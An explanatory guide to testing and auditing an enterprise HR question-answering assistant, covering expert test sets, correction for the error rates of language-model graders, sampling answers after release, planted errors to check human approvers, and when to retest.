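A test set is a collection of questions for which experts have already decided what the assistant should do. It should include questions employees have actually asked, because employees use words that experts wouldn't choose. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes an HR assistant at the software company SAP. HR experts compiled about 48,000 questions with model answers, and the team took about 41,000 more from the logs of earlier versions.

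Most organisations can start with a small set of test questions. In *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), economists wrote 60 questions for the assistant, with model answers and sources. If an assistant gets 54 of 60 right, its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. A set of this size can show that a new prompt has broken something, but it is too small to detect a slight improvement.

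The system should decline to answer some questions or pass them to a person. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the public record for the UK government's chatbot GOV.UK Chat, describes some test questions paired with an "ideal answer" and others with the category the software should assign them to. The table shows how HR could test the leave assistant.

| Question | Asker | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
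| "How many holiday days can I move to next year?" | Employee outside the excepted country | 5 days, citing the 2026 policy |
| The same question | Employee in the excepted country | Escalation to HR, without revealing the restricted document |
| "Can I keep eight days? My father died in May." | Any employee | The normal limit, and escalation to HR |
| "How much leave do I have left?" | Any employee | Abstention, with a link to the page that shows balances |

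Experts should also list every document that could support the answer. In SAP's test, the search ranked the expected article first for at most 22% of questions, partly because the collection held many near-identical articles for different regions and jobs. SAP's experts confirmed that some articles the test counted as wrong still contained the answer. An article for the wrong country might not contain it, so someone who knows the rules has to decide which articles count.

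Developers should see only part of the test set, so that the rest can show whether their fixes help with new questions.

### Grading the answers

Graders should record separately whether an answer is correct, whether it is complete, whether its source supports it, and whether the assistant should have answered at all. A single mark would hide the difference between an invented limit and an answer of "10 days" that links accurately to the 2024 policy. The six criteria in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also separate groundedness from accuracy and completeness.

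Experts often disagree about the same answer. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 86% of all answers. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts grading answers to professional questions agreed with a kappa of 0.589. In *PULSAR* (2026), a test of search over enterprise documents, three experts reached 0.84 to 0.96 when judging how completely answers covered a list of known facts. The tasks differed in other ways too, but reviewers probably agree more easily on "Does the reply give 5 days as the limit?" than on "Is this a good reply?"

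Two experts should grade some of the answers independently, and a third should settle any differences. If the two disagree because the policy is ambiguous, the content owner needs to rewrite it.

### Using a language model as a grader

A language model can grade thousands of replies overnight. It needs the experts' answer to compare with each reply, because a model given only the reply and its source would probably accept "10 days". Experts also have to grade some of the same replies so the organisation can measure how often the model is wrong.

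The share of answers that the model passes is usually not the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978:

a = (g + w − 1) / (c + w − 1)

Here a is the assistant's true accuracy, g is the share of all answers the grader passes, c is the share of correct answers it passes, and w is the share of wrong answers it fails. Suppose c is 90% and w is 70%. If the grader passes 84% of one assistant's answers, that assistant's true accuracy is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. If it passes 60% of a second assistant's answers, the true accuracy is 50%. The grader understates the first assistant's accuracy and overstates the second's, so a real gap of 40 points appears as 24.

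The corrected figure is still uncertain because c and w come from a limited number of expert grades. In one of the paper's examples, experts had to grade about 200 answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, no matter how many answers the model graded.

A high overall agreement rate can hide errors that all go in one direction. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), an expert agreed with the model grader on 80% of a sample of answers about heart recordings. The expert confirmed every answer the grader had passed but accepted nearly half of those it had failed. With a grader this strict, experts could limit their rechecking to the failed answers. A lenient grader is more dangerous because its mistakes are among the answers it passed, which nobody plans to recheck.

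Similar average scores can also hide disagreement about individual answers. Afzal and colleagues compared two model-based graders with an HR expert who graded 100 samples. Many of the graders' average scores were close to the expert's, and the authors conclude in their abstract that the graders were about as reliable as human evaluation. But the graders' scores for individual answers correlated poorly with the expert's, so SAP couldn't have relied on them to find the answers that needed fixing.

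The grader's error rates can also change when the organisation replaces the model that writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured c + w − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When the model Mistral Large graded biology answers, this measure was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the statistical support for this wrong result appeared strong. Experts therefore need to grade a new sample when the answering model changes.

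A model that grades its own answers might also favour them. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested this by having two other models regrade 16,800 answers, and found no significant favouritism. That is reassuring about the grader it tested, but another model might still favour its own answers.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

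GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the public rather than from staff, but it is one of the few services of this kind with a published accuracy score. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers and rated one accurate only if it met every standard for published government content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question, so the remaining 10% were not all false.

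The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only those answers, it answered about 79% of in-scope questions accurately. An organisation should therefore report accuracy and coverage together.

Morgan Stanley's internal assistant for financial advisers is closer to the systems discussed here, but less is public about its accuracy. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that advisers and prompt engineers graded summaries for accuracy and coherence, and that the team used the results to improve its prompts. The team also ran a set of sample questions every day to detect new weaknesses.

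OpenAI supplied the model, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success. It reports that over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant but gives no accuracy figure. High use suggests that advisers find the assistant helpful, but they could use it every day without noticing some of its mistakes.

### Sampling answers after release

Employees ask questions that nobody put in the test set, so an auditor should also grade a random sample of real answers. Suppose the auditor checks 300 and finds no serious errors. If 1% of all answers had serious errors, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives approximately this limit whenever the auditor finds no serious errors.

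If the auditor finds 6 serious errors in 300 answers, the best estimate of the serious error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many answers. These figures assume that the auditor notices every serious error. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the best estimate rises to 2.5%.

A random sample may contain too few answers about the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers a month, of which 200 are about reporting a data breach. A random sample of 300 would include about three of these. Even if half of the 200 were wrong, the sample would have about a 22% chance of containing none of those errors.

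The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each high-risk subject. If 60 answers about data breaches contain no serious errors, the rate for that subject is probably below 5%. That may still be too high, in which case the auditor should check all 200.

The overall error rate then has to reflect how common each subject is. Suppose the auditor finds 6 errors in 300 ordinary answers (2%) and 6 in 60 answers about data breaches (10%). If data breaches make up 1% of all questions, the overall estimate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 2.1%. Adding the two samples together would give 12 in 360, or 3.3%, which is too high because data breaches make up a much larger share of the sample than of all questions.

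*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a useful record for such samples, though it concerns AI-written research work. For each item, the company records whether and how a person reviewed it, how serious any defects were, and how long it took to discover them. HR could keep a similar record to see which errors approvers missed. However, if approvers get the harder questions, approved answers may contain more errors than unreviewed ones even when approval reduces errors.

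### Why ratings and complaints miss errors

An employee who believes "10 days" has no reason to complain and may well give the answer a thumbs up. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with an early Adobe assistant for business customers. More than half of the answers contained errors, yet users didn't seem to think the rate was that high. They left no rating on 76% of interactions, and one person gave about 30% of all ratings.

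Adobe responded by classifying errors according to whether users could notice and get around them. It ranked answers that look right but are wrong as the most serious, followed by visible failures that users can't get around, and then failures that users can fix by rephrasing the question. Several people labelled each answer, and specialists then studied a sample of the errors to find their causes.

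The framework is from 2024, but the classification is still useful because complaints mostly concern failures users can see. If complaints about the leave assistant fall, it may have become more accurate, or its wrong answers may have become more convincing.

GOV.UK Chat's ratings also changed much less than its accuracy. Nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, compared with 73% in the later app pilot. The users and the product differed, and the 73% seems to come from only 45 survey responses, so the comparison is rough. But a team that relied only on ratings would have had little evidence that the answers had improved.

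### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a deliberately wrong draft that a tester puts among the real ones to see whether the approver catches it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on checking AI judgment in science, recommends working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and changing one thing to create the error. For the leave question, the tester could replace the 2026 policy and its limit with the 2024 versions. If the approver passes the planted draft, the software must stop it from reaching an employee.

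A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues used this method with 20 primary care doctors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. A survey of the doctors' opinions alone would have looked reassuring.

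Airports routinely use planted errors. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and at many airports screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images on average. But other screeners judged that 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may find such images more easily than real weapons, so the 88% could overstate how often they find real ones.

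Reviewers may also work more carefully if they suspect a test. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how many real errors people catch. They note that AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way but have published no comparable tests of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

Planted errors can help people find real ones, as long as the two are similar. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that was present in only 10% of the pictures. They missed it less often when the researchers added pictures that contained it and pointed it out afterwards. When there were two target letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added pictures. Reviewing policies is a very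 different task, but similarity probably matters there too, so planted misspellings are unlikely to help approvers notice expired policies.

The test takes little time. If HR plants 30 drafts containing errors among 3,000, reviewing them takes approvers an extra hour in total, at two minutes per draft. If they catch 24, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. One month's result can therefore reveal a serious problem with the team, but it isn't enough to rank its members.

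### What a high approval rate can mean

A high approval rate, like Caddy's 80% pass rate, can mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers approve them carelessly. The table shows two imaginary HR teams with the same approval rate.

| Result | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts sent back | 36 | 40 |
| Correct drafts sent back | 4 | 0 |
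| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong answers approved | 4 | 60 |
| Planted errors found, out of 30 | 27 | 12 |
| Errors expected in a recheck of 300 approved drafts | about 1 | about 19 |

An organisation can plant errors in the answers sent for review to test whether approvers are checking them, and recheck approved answers to find mistakes the approvers missed. If approvers catch most of the planted errors but rechecking still turns up many mistakes, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

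The recheck should be blind: a second expert grades the drafts without knowing what the first decided. If both experts read the same full set of drafts, their results also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 18, and 12 of these are the same. The second expert found 60% of the errors the first had found. If that rate holds for all errors, there are 18 / 0.6, or 30, in total. Together the experts found 26, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both experts are unaware of the same fact, such as the country exception.

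### Edits, time and escalations

Software can record how much approvers edit. Hospitals already measure this for AI-drafted messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, a measure of how much text has changed, among the usual metrics. But edit distance doesn't measure how important a change is. Changing "10" to "5" can correct a serious error while altering fewer characters than a friendlier greeting might. Approvers should therefore record the reason for each edit.

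Very short review times are a warning sign. An approver who accepts a draft in four seconds can't have read the linked policy. A long review is weaker evidence of care, because the approver may have been on the phone. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that measured only speed and confidence could have wrongly concluded that the interface made reviews more accurate.

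For escalated questions, the expert can record whether the assistant's draft would have been good enough to send. If 210 of 300 drafts were, only 30% of the escalations needed a person. That may be reasonable if a mistake would cost £400, but if it would cost £20, the threshold is probably too high. The auditor's sample shows how many questions should have gone to a person but didn't.

Measurements are of little use if reviewers can't act on what they find. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to change an outcome, and whether they have done so. HR staff may catch most of the assistant's wrong answers, for example, but this protects nobody if managers always overrule their objections.

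### Comparing the whole arrangement

An organisation also needs to know whether the assistant and its reviewers together do better than the assistant alone or a specialist alone. It can take several hundred real questions and collect the assistant's unreviewed answer, an answer from an HR specialist working without the assistant, and the answer from the full process. Experts then grade all three without knowing where each came from. The organisation should also record how much staff time each answer took and how long the employee waited.

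*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the ideal as people and AI together performing better than either alone. A process can be worth having without meeting this demanding standard. Suppose the assistant alone is wrong on 6% of questions, while HR alone and the full process are each wrong on 3%. If HR spends ten minutes on each question when working alone but an average of two with the assistant, the process saves an average of eight minutes per question without losing accuracy.

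*i.AI's approach to evaluation* suggests a non-inferiority test for such cases. The organisation decides in advance how much worse the new process may be, then checks whether the results rule out a larger loss. This can take many questions. An organisation would need about 1,100 in each group just to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%, though fewer may be enough if every process answers the same questions.

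The comparison also depends on which people the organisation chooses. i.AI asks whether the standard should be an expert or an average worker. If employees would otherwise ask a colleague who remembers the 2024 limit, a fair comparison includes that colleague's accuracy.

A trial in daily use should assign whole teams to either the assistant or the old process. When i.AI assigned individuals instead, some people without access to a tool borrowed colleagues' laptops to use it.

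### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system, documents and people that the organisation tested. The table lists changes that should prompt a new test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the answers | The full test set, the confidence threshold and the model grader's error rates |
| New search settings or prompts | The full test set, especially questions the documents can't answer |
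| A new or retired policy | Every question that depends on it |
| New permissions, or staff in a new country | The same questions from each kind of account |
| New approvers or a heavier workload | Planted errors and blind rechecks |
| A sudden rise in corrections or escalations | A new random sample from the affected subject |

Some of these changes happen all the time. For example, the roughly 100,000 pages that GOV.UK Chat searches change daily. Experts can't regrade everything each day, but software can rerun the test set overnight, as Morgan Stanley's does, and send unexpected results to a person.

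The test set needs a content owner too. If HR raises the leave limit to 7 days and nobody updates the expected answer, the test will fail the correct reply and pass the outdated one.
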